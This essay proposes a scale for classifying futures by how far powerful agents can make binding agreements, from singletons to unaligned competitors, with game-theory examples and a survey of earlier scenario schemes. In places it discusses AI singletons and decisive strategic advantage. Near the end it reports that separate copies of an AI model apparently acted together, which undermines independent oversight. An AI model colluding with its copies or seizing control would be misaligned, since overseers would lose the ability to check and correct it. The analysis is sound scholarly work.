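# Classifying Possible Futures by How Far Powerful Agents Coordinate

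## The idea of sorting futures by coordination

People who think about the long-run future sort possible worlds in several ways, such as by their technology or by whether humanity survives. Another way is by how far the most powerful agents act together. At one end of this scale, a single agent controls everything that matters. At the other, many agents with different goals compete, and no agreement binds any of them. The idea draws on international relations, bargaining theory, evolutionary competition and scenario planning, and it seems to have no standard version.

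Two invented futures illustrate the idea. In both, two powers govern most of the world in 2150. They have the same factories, the same sensors and the same new weapon, which can destroy an opponent's armed forces within an hour. Neither government wants to use it, and both populations would rather spend the money on something else.

In the first future, the two powers set up a joint inspectorate a generation ago, gave it its own forces and let it enter any site. When one of them starts to build more weapons than the treaty allows, the inspectors find the factory and close it. Both governments know this, so they rarely try, and each keeps a small stock. In the second future, no such body exists, so each government has to assume that the other is building weapons, and builds them too. After twenty years, each spends a tenth of its economy on the weapon. Each also fears losing its forces to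 a surprise attack, so it now gives its leaders four minutes to judge a warning instead of an hour, and a faulty sensor could start a war that nobody wants.

The two worlds have the same technology, and people in them want the same things. The worlds differ in whether powerful agents can make an agreement that holds.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is anything that has goals and acts on them, such as a person, a state, an institution, a machine, or a coalition of these. A *top-level agent* is one that no other agent can reliably overrule. Kansas and Colorado are agents, but neither is top-level, because the Supreme Court can settle their disputes over the water of the Arkansas River. President Harry Truman used this example in a 1948 speech because he thought a world court could settle disputes between nations in the same way. The United States and China are top-level agents today because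 no court or army could make either one comply. The word "reliably" leaves some cases unclear, such as a small state whose large neighbour usually but not always gets its way.

The *coordination level* of a world is how far its top-level agents can reach and keep arrangements that all of them prefer to acting separately. A world where governments regularly sign treaties and then break them has a low coordination level, because keeping arrangements counts as much as reaching them.

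The top of the scale is a *singleton*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain has to include everyone within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed nearby, but many singletons could share one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

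Under this definition, a singleton could be anything from a democratic world republic to a superintelligent machine, and it could be good or bad. Bostrom says that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and he thinks a species with this ability may develop very differently from one without it. The 2150 world with the joint inspectorate has a lot of coordination but no singleton. The inspectorate can stop a weapons programme, but it sets no taxes and draws no borders, and the two powers could perhaps abolish it if they agreed to.

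*Unipolar* and *multipolar* describe whether power has one centre or several. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki page on a discussion forum where AI is a main topic, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. This definition doesn't cover how far agents agree, so both futures of 2150 are multipolar even though they are far apart on the scale. Scholars of international relations often use "unipolar" for the years after the Cold War, when the United States was by far the strongest state. Even then it could not reliably overrule Russia or China, so a world that is unipolar in their sense can still have several top-level agents.

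*Unaligned competitors* are top-level agents that have different goals and no binding agreements with one another. Two governments that each care sincerely for their own citizens are unaligned competitors if they have no binding agreement with each other. "Unaligned" here does not carry its usual meaning in AI safety, where it describes a system that lacks the goals its makers intended and is often dangerous to people.

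### The prisoner's dilemma

Two powers that both dislike an arms race can still end up in one. The standard explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Powers A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or to arm, without knowing what the other will choose. The illustrative numbers below show how good each result is for each power, with A's payoff first.

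| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A arms** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 7 by arming and 5 by restraining. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 0 by restraining. Arming is better for A in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both arm and each gets 2, when each could have had 5 if both had restrained. Neither has made a mistake or acted out of malice. As Bostrom points out, arms races are costly even when nobody fights.

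Talking alone doesn't help, because a power that has promised restraint still does better by arming. Changing the payoffs does help. Suppose an enforcer imposes a penalty of 3 on any power that arms. Arming against a restrained opponent now brings 4 instead of 7, which is less than the 5 from restraint, and arming against an armed opponent brings −1 instead of 2, which is less than the 0 from restraint. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the other side does, and with these payoffs any penalty above 2 has the same effect. The enforcer has to detect arming and be able to collect the penalty, but it doesn't have to be a world government.

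Restraint is also possible without an enforcer, which explains why the scale has a middle. Suppose the two powers face the same choice every year and can see what the other did. Each restrains itself as long as the other does, but arms for good after a breach. A power that cheats gains 2 once (7 instead of 5) and loses 3 in every later year (2 instead of 5). Let *d* be the chance each year that the game continues for another year. The expected number of later years is then *d*/(1 − *d*), so cheating brings no net gain if 3*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 2, which means that *d* is at least 0.4. Restraint can therefore hold here even when the game is somewhat more likely to end each year than to continue.

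This fails if a power can arm in secret. It also fails if being the only one to arm for a year is enough to win permanently, because the cheat would then never face the later consequences. Bostrom takes the second possibility seriously, suggesting that an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

Real rivalries may have different payoffs. If the 7 were a 4, each power would prefer restraint as long as it expected the other to show restraint too. The problem would then be a lack of trust, and credible reassurance might be enough to solve it. But the original payoffs do fit some important cases. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi attributes the failure of nuclear disarmament to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. He thinks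 one could say similar things about pandemics and climate change.

### Where the idea comes from

Scholars of international relations call the absence of any authority above states *anarchy*. States under anarchy can still trade, honour treaties and stay at peace for decades, but nobody can compel them to. Kenneth Waltz made the concept central to the field with his *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where he argued that states must look after their own security because nobody else will.

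David Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, placed anarchy and its opposite, hierarchy, on a continuum of security relations between states, running from anarchic alliances to hierarchic empires. In his account, a relationship's position depends on who holds the rights of residual control, roughly the right to decide whatever the parties' agreement leaves open. He argued that states choose a position by weighing two effects of greater hierarchy, which reduces the losses they expect from a partner's opportunism but increases what they have to spend on governing. His cases were the early postwar relations of the United States with Western Europe and of the Soviet Union with Eastern Europe.

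This is a clear forerunner of a coordination scale, though Lake was sorting relationships rather than whole worlds. In later work he warned against confusing the two, writing that the international system as a whole is anarchic but that this doesn't make every relationship within it anarchic. States in hierarchical relationships spent significantly less on defence, relative to the size of their economies, than states outside them.

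Plans for a world government are the second source. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 for a league of independent republics, because he expected a single world government to become a tyranny. The large practical attempts followed the two world wars. The First World War killed almost ten million people and the Second over fifty million, and after each, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, ordinary people and politicians tried to establish an order that could prevent another such war. The League of Nations had no army, and the great powers it depended on to enforce its decisions were reluctant to do so. After 1945 some people wanted to go well beyond the United Nations. Albert Einstein called for a world government in an open letter in 1947, and the United World Federalists claimed 47,000 American members in 1949.

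The Cold War ended most of this. The American diplomat Sumner Welles could not imagine the Soviet Union joining a world government unless its capital was in Moscow, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suspected that the idea was a cover for someone else's domination. Both men had identified a problem that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out. Two rivals may agree that an enforcer would be good for both of them and still disagree about who should control it.

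The scale entered the study of the far future through *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson wanted to improve the social theory behind the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He modelled a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. He assumed that the colonists want different things and are free to act on their wishes, and that nobody enforces property rights in an unoccupied star, so whoever arrives first keeps it. After long enough, the founders' wishes no longer influence the frontier. The colonists there are the ones who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, because anyone slower has fallen behind.

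Lack of coordination is an assumption in that model. Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) treated coordination as a variable, and his chapter is probably the closest anyone has come to stating the scale directly. He wrote that the kinds of colonist that will fill space depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In most of biology, coordination is local. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but beyond that they compete. Humans coordinate much better, through markets and governments, but have no strong planetary government. At the extreme, Hanson imagined a stable central government that keeps all colonists to nearly the same personality for a million years. Expansion would then be slow if those colonists wanted it to be.

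In Hanson's account, the era ends once enough colonists with different aims are too far away and moving too fast for the centre to threaten or reward them. He went on to analyse the uncoordinated case, but claimed only at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.

Bostrom's note on singletons, which appeared in a journal in 2006, wrote up remarks he had first published in 2002. It lists Hanson's colonisation race among the problems that a singleton could solve. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "unipolar" and "multipolar" the usual labels for futures shaped by one machine intelligence or by several. LessWrong still points readers to the book for multipolar outcomes.

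### What a planner can do with it

Planners already sort futures in similar ways. CSIS's *Four Scenarios for Geopolitical Order in 2025-2030*, from a Washington think tank, uses two axes that it treats as the most important variables: the relative influence of the United States and China, and the relationship between them. The first describes how power is distributed, while the second is much closer to a level of coordination. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined eight scenarios for the geopolitical effects of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any work a human can), and looked at how centralised or decentralised development might help or harm the United States. Centralisation also describes who holds power, and two equally decentralised worlds can differ as much as the two versions of 2150.

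Separating agreement from power is practical because it helps show which work would be useful. An adviser in the second 2150 should probably spend her time on inspection and penalties. In the first, that work is already done, and she should worry about who appoints the inspectors. If Hanson is right that coordination can become impossible after a certain point, some measures are also worth taking only before it.

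A low coordination level gives a planner reason to look for ruinous competition, but does not prove that it will occur. Assadi describes an *evolutionary future*, one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and finds three conditions that could each prevent it. Two of them, world government and strong multilateral coordination, are forms of coordination. The third is a strong defensive advantage. If defence is easy enough, each community can ignore its competitors and live as it likes without any agreement.

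To use the scale, a planner must first define it and divide it into levels distinct enough that two people would put the same world at the same level. The planner then places a particular world on the scale, using evidence such as who can overrule whom and which agreements have held despite a strong temptation to break them. The next steps are to work out which conflicts remain possible at that level, estimate how likely each level is to come about and to last, and compare how good or bad the levels would be. Deciding what to do now comes last because it depends on both the likelihoods and the values. A very bad level that is nearly certain whatever anyone does may deserve less effort than a moderately bad one that a treaty could still prevent.

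## Defining the scale and dividing it into levels

Two analysts placing the same world on the scale will probably disagree at first, even if they agree on all the facts, because people interpret "coordination" differently. Some count the powers, some look at which is strongest, and some ask whether the powers want the same things.

### Four things that "coordination" can mean

The simplest measure is the number of top-level agents. A single agent has no peers to make agreements with, while two hundred agents form 19,900 pairs that could come into conflict. This number doesn't capture how power is distributed. Two equally powerful agents are in a different position from one powerful agent and nine weaker ones that it can hurt but not reliably overrule.

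Another factor is how similar the agents' goals are. Two powers that both want the same forest to stay standing need very few institutions to protect it. The last factor is the ability to make and enforce agreements, and it is the only one that differs between the two versions of 2150.

The four are partly linked. A single top-level agent needs no agreements with equals, and if everyone has the same goals, there may be nothing to enforce. One very strong power can also police agreements among the rest, so concentrated power sometimes makes enforcement easier. But the links are loose, so an analyst who measures one can easily get another wrong.

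International relations scholars also use "coordination" in a narrower sense. Gordeeva (2016), in *A transforming international system and the three approaches to the security dilemma*, distinguishes it from "cooperation". Cooperation in this sense solves problems like the prisoner's dilemma, where sharing information and checking on each other lets both sides escape a result they both dislike. Coordination applies to the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart but disagree about where to go. Both ways of spending the evening together are on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning neither person can do better unless the other does worse. When states face a choice like this, the result reflects who has more power.

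The coordination level covers both problems. The powers in the peaceful 2150 had to escape a prisoner's dilemma about weapons and also agree on who would appoint the inspectors, which is more like the couple deciding how to spend their evening.

### Hard cases for a single line

Coordination is not one quantity, because some worlds have no single obvious place on the scale. Two of the hardest to place come from Bostrom, who allows singletons that look nothing like a government.

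In one scenario, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts those values and everyone who holds them as a single agency. There are still many separate actors, power may be spread evenly among them, and they have no treaty because they don't need one. An analyst would put this world near the bottom of the scale if they counted the actors, but at the top if they looked at goals.

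Convergence on the same goal removes conflict between cultures only if they all want the same state of the world, whoever benefits. If every culture wants its own people to own the galaxy, they have the same goal in a sense, but they will fight over it. The convergence also has to last. A singleton by definition can prevent internal threats to its supremacy, so cultures that agree form a singleton only if they could and would stop any one of them that changed its mind. Otherwise, they are independent powers that happen to agree at the moment.

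Bostrom's other unusual case is a self-enforcing moral code, which requires its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough agents have joined, the rest are better off joining too, so the code can become universal without any central authority.

A small model with invented numbers shows how many agents must already follow the code before another agent benefits from joining. Suppose that following the code reduces an agent's benefit by 1, that full preferential treatment adds 4, and that a share *p* of all agents already follow. A follower then gets 4*p* − 1, and an open outsider gets 0, so joining is better than staying out once *p* is above a quarter. But an agent could also pretend to follow. If followers detect half of pretenders, pretending brings 2*p* on average, and honest membership is better only when *p* is above a half. If they detect fewer than a quarter,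 pretending is always better than honest membership, even when everyone else has joined. Bostrom says that the code can spread only if monitoring and enforcement are feasible enough, and the model suggests that this condition matters a lot.

He adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A code that only forbade theft would leave most large decisions open, so its followers would remain separate powers that agreed only on that rule.

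The opposite problem arises when a single power dominates the world but has factions inside it. Suppose one state is stronger than all others combined, and its army, security service and president each want something different. From abroad, this world looks unipolar. Whether it has one top-level agent depends on whether the president can reliably overrule the army. If not, the army is also a top-level agent, even if the constitution puts the president in command.

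Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, face the same counting problem when they classify the ways people delegate work to AI systems. They treat an institution as one stakeholder if it is internally aligned and organised enough for an AI system to model it as a single human, and they leave it as an open research question when that is true. They also point out that the count can change, since the creators of a powerful system might act as one party while building it, then split over how to use it once it works and the stakes are higher. An analyst should therefore count agents with a particular decision in mind, because a government may be united on a minor issue but divided over a war.

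The last hard case is a pair of hostile blocs, each perfectly united. Suppose ten states form two blocs of five. Of the 45 pairs of states, 20 are in the same bloc, so 44 percent of pairs coordinate completely. If nine states joined one bloc and left the tenth alone, the figure would be 80 percent. Both figures leave out the risk that the two sides will fight, and unity may make a war larger by letting each bloc mobilise all its members. Because a bloc can overrule its member states, they are no longer top-level agents, which leaves only two top-level agents with no agreement between them.

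These cases suggest that the analyst should first identify the top-level agents by asking who can overrule whom, then grade the agreements between them. The analyst should note power and goals separately. The number of agents determines the level only at the top of the scale, where a single agency remains.

### Can the level be a number?

A percentage would be convenient, and there is a natural way to try for one. Let *V* be the total value that the top-level agents achieve between them, *V*₀ the total they would get without any coordination, and *V*\* the best total possible. Then

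score = (*V* − *V*₀) / (*V*\* − *V*₀).

This score is 0 when the agents do no better than they would without coordinating, and 1 when they capture all the available gains from coordinating. In the arms-race game between A and B, the payoffs total 2 + 2 = 4 if both arm and 5 + 5 = 10 if both show restraint, so an arms race scores 0 and a kept treaty scores 1.

Now suppose A arms while B restrains itself. A gets 7 and B gets 0, so the score is (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.5. The formula puts this world halfway to perfect coordination, although the powers have no agreement and B is worse off than in an open arms race. A world in which both powers kept a treaty in half of all years and raced in the other half would also average 0.5, but a planner would want to treat the two worlds very differently.

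The units cause another problem. Payoffs like these record how strongly each power prefers one result to another, but nothing fixes the size of A's unit relative to B's. Multiplying all of B's payoffs by ten changes neither the situation nor what B would choose, but it does change the scores. The best total becomes 70, which occurs when B arms while A restrains itself, so this exploitation scores 1 and mutual restraint falls to about 0.69.

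The score also fails in some of the worlds a planner would most like to grade. A single agent has nobody to coordinate with, so its actual, uncoordinated and best totals may all be the same, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. The same happens if everyone's goals already match so well that acting separately produces the best result.

Game theorists have a related measure called the *price of anarchy*. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced it in 1999 to study how much a network loses when its users all choose selfishly. It compares the best possible result with the worst *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In the standard example, drivers can take a wide road that always takes an hour, or a narrow one that takes an hour if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Every driver takes the narrow road,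 since it is never slower, and everyone spends an hour. If they split evenly between the roads, the average would be 45 minutes, which is the best possible average. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or 4/3.

For the arms race, the price of anarchy is 10/4 = 2.5. It depends on the situation the powers face, so it stays at 2.5 whether or not they sign a treaty. The score measures how much of the possible gain they have captured. A world can have a high price of anarchy and a score of 1 because its powers have solved a dangerous problem. It can also have a price of anarchy close to 1 and a score of 0 because they have left a trivial problem unsolved. A planner would worry most about a world with a high price of anarchy and a low score.

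The two measures also fail in different ways. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the score for exploitation at 0.5 but cuts the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 1.25. To use either measure, we must also decide what "without coordination" means when a game has more than one equilibrium. If the reward for arming alone is 4 instead of 7, mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria. The price of anarchy always uses the worst equilibrium, which is reasonable but may underestimate how well powers that trust each other a little would do.

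A partial fix is to calculate each power's gain separately, as a share of what it would have gained from mutual restraint. When A exploits B, A's share is (7 − 2)/(5 − 2), or about 1.67, and B's is (0 − 2)/(5 − 2), or about −0.67. Taking the lower of the two puts exploitation below the arms race, where both shares are 0. Changing the units also no longer affects the ranking. However, the analyst now has to choose which agreement to compare with. That is easy in this game, but when several good agreements divide the gains differently, the powers themselves may disagree about which one to choose.

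Numbers can help with a single well-defined dispute, as long as the analyst also checks that the arrangement leaves nobody worse off. A whole world contains thousands of disputes with no common unit, so a decimal score would imply more precision than the analyst has, and it is more honest to use levels with clear tests.

### What earlier divisions sort on

Many people have already classified possible futures. Most of their schemes sort by something other than agreements, which suits their purposes, so a planner can't simply adopt one.

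Bostrom's split between singletons and everything else tracks one important ability, solving global coordination problems, but "everything else" is a huge category that includes both versions of 2150. *Outlining the opposite of a singleton* (2018), a blog essay by Technically Exists, tries to describe the opposite end of the scale. It defines a *pure replicator* as an agent that optimises for its own reproduction, and a *replicator world* as one where every highest-level agency is a pure replicator. An agency is highest-level if it isn't part of a larger one in the way a cell is part of an animal. The essay argues that such agencies couldn't form a government or even an economy, because each would leave any joint effort to the others.

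That picture of one terrible world is memorable, but it defines the far end of the scale by what the agents want. Two governments that care about their own citizens but have no treaty with each other would not count as the far end, although they can ruin each other in an arms race. The argument also seems too strong. Purely selfish players can keep a bargain if they expect to meet again, and a replicator could leave more offspring by keeping one. Part of the conclusion is true by definition, because an organisation of highest-level agencies would itself be a higher-level agency. The author called the essay a first attempt and expected to change the concept significantly.

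Critch and Krueger classify delegation by the number of human stakeholders, followed by the number of AI systems. In *single/multi* delegation, for example, one stakeholder uses several systems, and in *multi/multi*, several stakeholders use several systems. Their multiplicity thesis is that the single/single case won't last, because soon after one stakeholder can effectively delegate to one powerful system, others will have incentives to get a share of the control or to copy the system's abilities. This is a useful warning for anyone whose forecast depends on there being only one stakeholder or one system. But multi/multi is a very broad category. Their examples of what might happen in it include both the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by banning certain chemicals, and the 2010 stock market "flash crash", which they attribute to the trading algorithms of competing firms.

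*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023, first published in Japanese in 2018) extends Bostrom's split to four scenarios by asking what would stop one machine from taking over. In the singleton scenario, one machine gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. In the multipolar scenario, such an advantage is technically possible, but treaties, politics or the machines' own interactions prevent it. In the ecosystem scenario, limits on performance make such an advantage impossible, and many machines depend on one another in a network that nobody can switch off. In the upper-bound scenario, machines never reach human ability.

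Takahashi's dividing lines are mostly physical and computational. For example, a small lead in computing power may give little advantage, because many prediction problems get harder so quickly that even a large increase in power lets a machine predict only slightly further ahead. These dividing lines help in estimating whether a singleton could arise, but they are less useful once several powers exist, because a treaty appears only as one possible obstacle to a singleton.

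Inoue (2026), in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, matches the singleton, multipolar and ecosystem scenarios with Aristotle's forms of government, which depend on how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good or for themselves. A singleton corresponds to a monarchy or a tyranny, a multipolar world to an aristocracy or an oligarchy, and an ecosystem to what Aristotle called a polity or to mob rule. Inoue thinks the aristocratic version of a multipolar world is highly improbable because competition makes cooperation so hard to sustain.

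The classification includes who benefits, which many divisions leave out. But the match is poor in the middle of the table, because Aristotle's few rulers govern one city together, while rival powers don't govern anything together unless they have already reached an agreement. In Inoue's multipolar and ecosystem cases, the difference between the good form and the bad one is largely whether coordination mechanisms work, yet the table doesn't list the ability to agree separately.

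International relations comes closer. In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), Morton Kaplan described six international systems. His balance-of-power system needs at least five major states that follow certain rules, such as stopping a war before it eliminates a major state. The loose bipolar system has two blocs, some neutral states and a body like the United Nations. In the tight bipolar system, the neutral states and the world body have disappeared or no longer matter. The universal system resembles a world confederation, and the hierarchical system turns states into subdivisions of a single order. In the unit veto system, every state has weapons that can destroy any attacker.

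Several of Kaplan's systems would fit on a coordination scale, and the rule against eliminating major states is a good example of restraint without an enforcer. However, the six systems differ in several ways at once. The number of blocs defines two of them, a kind of weapon defines another, and the strength of a central body defines two more. Unit veto can't be ranked above or below tight bipolarity without knowing what the states with the weapons have agreed. Gordeeva's own division is shorter and easier to put in order. It runs from a federal world government, through a "mature anarchy" in which states hand some functions to international bodies, to a balance of power between blocs. It leaves out the single agent that isn't a government and the world with no stable balance.

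Scenario planners usually look ten to twenty years ahead and choose variables that suit that period. *Scenarios for 2040*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, builds five futures from three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritise. *Scenarios of Evolving Global Order* (Samson, Kalash and colleagues, 2024) arranges five futures along a line, but by how much they differ from the present, from modest reform of existing institutions to complete transformation. Replacing the system through a "global grand bargain", with new monitoring bodies and dispute procedures, is a bigger change than reform, and disorder is a bigger change still. Coordination could therefore rise and then fall along the line.

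The most helpful contrast here comes from the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Four GEO Scenarios* (2026), which looks at the world economy in 2040. In "G vs G", the United States and China use trade and finance against each other. In "G2", they are still rivals but have signed an AI safety agreement and a pact that limits economic coercion. Both scenarios involve the same two powers, so they differ mainly in what those powers have agreed. The other two scenarios are based on American withdrawal and on the power of technology firms. The set excludes a global war and a Chinese hegemon, mainly as too implausible for its purposes, so it covers only the middle of a coordination scale.

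*Global Block Formation?* (Jungbluth, Kastner and colleagues, 2026) places six scenarios for 2035 on two axes, the number of dominant power configurations and their stability. Stability is different from agreement. Two powers that agree on nothing may have a very stable relationship because a war would destroy them both, while a carefully negotiated treaty may collapse after an election. Early in the project, the team outlined separate "confrontational" and "consensual" bipolar worlds, but the published set has one bipolar scenario, in which China and the United States form a fragile pair that relies on informal deals.

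At the other extreme, *60+ Possible Futures*, a forum post, sorts mainly by whether anyone builds artificial general intelligence and whether humans survive. It puts an enforced treaty and a world government with total surveillance together under "futures without AGI", and divides worlds with many competing machines among several categories according to what happens to humans. This is a sensible way to organise a list about survival, but readers who want to know what competition between machines tends to lead to would have to gather the cases themselves.

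A quick way to compare the divisions is to see whether each one can tell the two versions of 2150 apart.

| Division | Sorts on | Separates the treaty world from the arms race? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Whether one agency is at the top | No |
| Technically Exists | What the highest-level agencies want | No, neither world has pure replicators |
| Critch and Krueger | Number of human stakeholders and AI systems | No |
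| Takahashi | What prevents a decisive advantage | No |
| Inoue | Number of rulers and who benefits | Yes, if the treaty serves the common good |
| Kaplan | Blocs, weapons and central bodies | Partly |
| Gordeeva | Who regulates relations between states | Yes |
| ODNI | Severity of challenges, engagement, priorities | Not clearly |
| Samson and colleagues | Distance from the present order | No, all five scenarios assume a multipolar rather than a bipolar world |
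| Blavatnik School of Government | More than a dozen economic and political variables | Yes, as "G2" and "G vs G" |
| Jungbluth and colleagues | Number and stability of configurations | Only if the arms race counts as unstable |

### Five levels and their entry tests

The working division below keeps the Blavatnik scenarios' separation between the two giants and extends it to both ends of the scale. It is new and not established in the literature, and its tests are proposals. A world belongs to the first level, counting from the top, whose test it passes.

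| Level | Entry test |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One set of goals settles everything that matters, and nobody with other goals can change the result |
| Many agents under one enforced order | Agents pursue different goals, but the order can compel the strongest of them even on matters they never agreed to hand over |
| Independent powers with enforced agreements | On the most dangerous matters, agreements would hold even if the parties knew that their dealings were about to end |
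| Independent powers with informal restraint | Powers give up gains that they could safely take today, because they expect the same from others tomorrow |
| Unaligned competitors | The world passes none of the tests above |

The top two levels are both singletons in Bostrom's sense, but they need separate places because he says a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain a huge variety of independent agents, as a liberal democracy does, and those agents could even decide its goals through elections. A world republic with quarrelling parties is therefore many agents under one enforced order, while a superintelligent machine that has replaced or absorbed everyone else is a single agent. A "transcending upload", Bostrom's term for a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced to superintelligence, is also a single agent if it takes over the world and leaves no one else any influence.

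Some enforced orders would be hard to see. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that is almost undetectable in daily life and only guarantees a few background conditions, such as security. The people living under it might think they were independent powers with unusually good luck. *60+ Possible Futures* contains a similar case, an AI that stays passive for centuries and acts only to stop humans from building another one. Such a machine is a singleton if it is able to control the major features of its domain, even if it rarely does so. A world where the machine could settle a border dispute but chooses not to therefore still has one enforced order, while the human powers remain independent if all it can do is block rival machines.

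The line between one enforced order and enforced agreements depends on who decides matters that no written rule covers. Lake used this idea, called residual control, to compare alliances with empires. If a new question comes up in the peaceful 2150, such as who may mine the Moon, the two powers decide it, and the inspectors have no authority unless the powers grant some. The powers are therefore still top-level agents. In a world republic, the central government would decide, and a province that objected would have to obey.

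An agreement counts as enforced, rather than as informal restraint, if it would still hold after the parties learned that their relationship would end next year. A large enough penalty for arming still deters in the final year. Restraint that rests only on the hope of future cooperation disappears, because a cheat has no future cooperation left to lose. Even a formal treaty can fail this test if nobody would enforce it. An agreement can pass without a court or a written text, for example because its members will automatically and immediately cut off trade with a cheat.

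It matters which agreements the analyst looks at. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has real enforcement, since it bans trade in the restricted chemicals with countries outside the agreement, but it didn't settle what the nuclear powers might do to each other. The table therefore refers to the "most dangerous matters", meaning those that could end a top-level agent's existence or independence. Without this restriction, almost any world would pass, because almost any world has a working treaty on something like postal service.

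A power shows informal restraint if it could destroy a rival's unprotected satellites without immediate punishment but leaves them alone because it wants its own to survive. A power that holds back only because it would be destroyed the same day is acting out of fear, since attacking wouldn't benefit it even in the short term. Lack of interest doesn't count as restraint either, so two powers that ignore each other for centuries behind excellent defences are still unaligned competitors.

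The hard cases now fit on the scale, though some depend on further details. Agents whose values have converged completely and durably count as a single agent made of many bodies. A self-enforcing moral code counts as one enforced order if it covers most large decisions, and as enforced agreements if it covers only a few dangerous ones. The dominant power with factions is one enforced order if its centre can compel the army. If it can't, the level depends on what the army and the centre have agreed. Two united but hostile blocs are unaligned competitors, unless they observe some limits towards each other.

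### When to use fewer levels, or another axis

Some questions need fewer than five levels. Bostrom's split between worlds with one enforced order and worlds without one may be enough for a planner who wants to know whether anyone could stop a technology that a single cheat could use to destroy everyone else. The split also works well for Hanson's race to colonise the stars, which a single uncontrolled group of colonists can start.

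Three levels are enough for rough comparisons, such as a workshop where people have an afternoon to place a dozen scenarios. The planner can merge the top two levels, merge enforced agreements with informal restraint, and keep unaligned competitors as a separate level. The first merger hides the difference between a single agent and an enforced order, which hardly matters to someone who cares only about avoiding war between powers but matters a great deal to someone who cares about whether different ways of life survive. The planner should skip the second merger if the decision is about what to build, because inspectors and automatic penalties strengthen enforced agreements, while regular contact and a long shared future strengthen informal restraint.

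Sometimes the missing information isn't about agreements, so more levels wouldn't help but a second axis might. Jungbluth and colleagues began with a long list of influences on world order, from currencies to climate, and found that most of them overlapped. They then chose axes about which expectations varied widely and which captured the differences between possible futures that mattered. The same criteria work for a second axis here, which should separate worlds that are at the same level but call for different plans.

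For judging how good a future is, the best second axis is usually the agents' goals. Two single agents may want opposite things, so a planner who recorded only the level could put a very good future and a very bad one in the same class. Inoue's distinction between ruling for the common good and ruling for oneself is a simple version of this axis. For forecasts over the next decade or two, the distribution of power is probably more useful, because a treaty between equals can break down for different reasons than a treaty that one powerful agent enforces on its neighbours.

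The five levels and three degrees of concentration of power give fifteen combinations, some of which are likely to be rare. A single agent combined with evenly spread power looks like a contradiction, and Bostrom's convergence of values is one of the few ways it could occur.

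## Placing a world on the scale

The entry tests apply to whole worlds, but an analyst can only look up smaller facts, such as who obeyed whom, what a treaty covers and who inspects. The procedure below uses these facts to assign the world an overall level. Like the five levels, it is a proposal, not an established method.

1. Fix the domain and the period.
2. List the agents in the domain that no other agent can reliably overrule.
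3. Decide whether copies, allies and subsidiaries count as one agent or several.
4. List the agreements between the agents, including unwritten ones.
5. For each agreement, find out who checks it, who enforces it and what an agent would gain by breaking it.
6. Give each issue a level.
7. Only then give the whole world a level.

The order matters because an analyst who starts from an overall impression, such as "this is another cold war", will tend to notice the agreements that fit it.

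### Where the domain ends

For Bostrom, a world government is no singleton if independent space colonies are within reach, but what is within reach depends on the period.

Suppose a world government rules everyone on Earth, and the only independent colony is at a star 20 light years away. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light take 200 years to get there. An analyst making a 50-year plan can probably ignore the colony and call the government a singleton, but in a 500-year plan the colony is a second top-level agent, even though neither has changed. A colony on Mars, a few months away, would count as a second agent for almost any plan.

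Ship travel time may also be the wrong measure, because a radio signal crosses 20 light years in 20 years. If a message could do serious harm, for example by giving a discontented province the design of a new weapon, the colony belongs in the 50-year analysis too. The analyst should identify what could do damage soonest, then check whether a slightly wider domain would change the level.

### Which bodies count as one agent

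Two bodies count as one agent on an issue if a single decision reliably determines what both of them do. Legal ties suggest this but don't prove it. A parent company can usually dismiss a subsidiary's directors, so the two normally count as one agent.

The best evidence of whether allies are separate agents is how they settled a past disagreement. In 1956, American financial pressure helped make Britain call off its invasion of Egypt. Ten years later, France took its forces out of NATO's joint military command, and the United States couldn't stop it. France was therefore a separate agent in military matters, while Britain's independence was more doubtful.

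Copies of a computer program are harder to count. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly separate copies of a model had acted together. A wrong count is especially dangerous if the copies are supposed to check something. Five independent overseers who each have a 20 percent chance of missing a breach will all miss only about one breach in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032), but if they act as one, they will miss one in five.

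### What keeps an agreement in place

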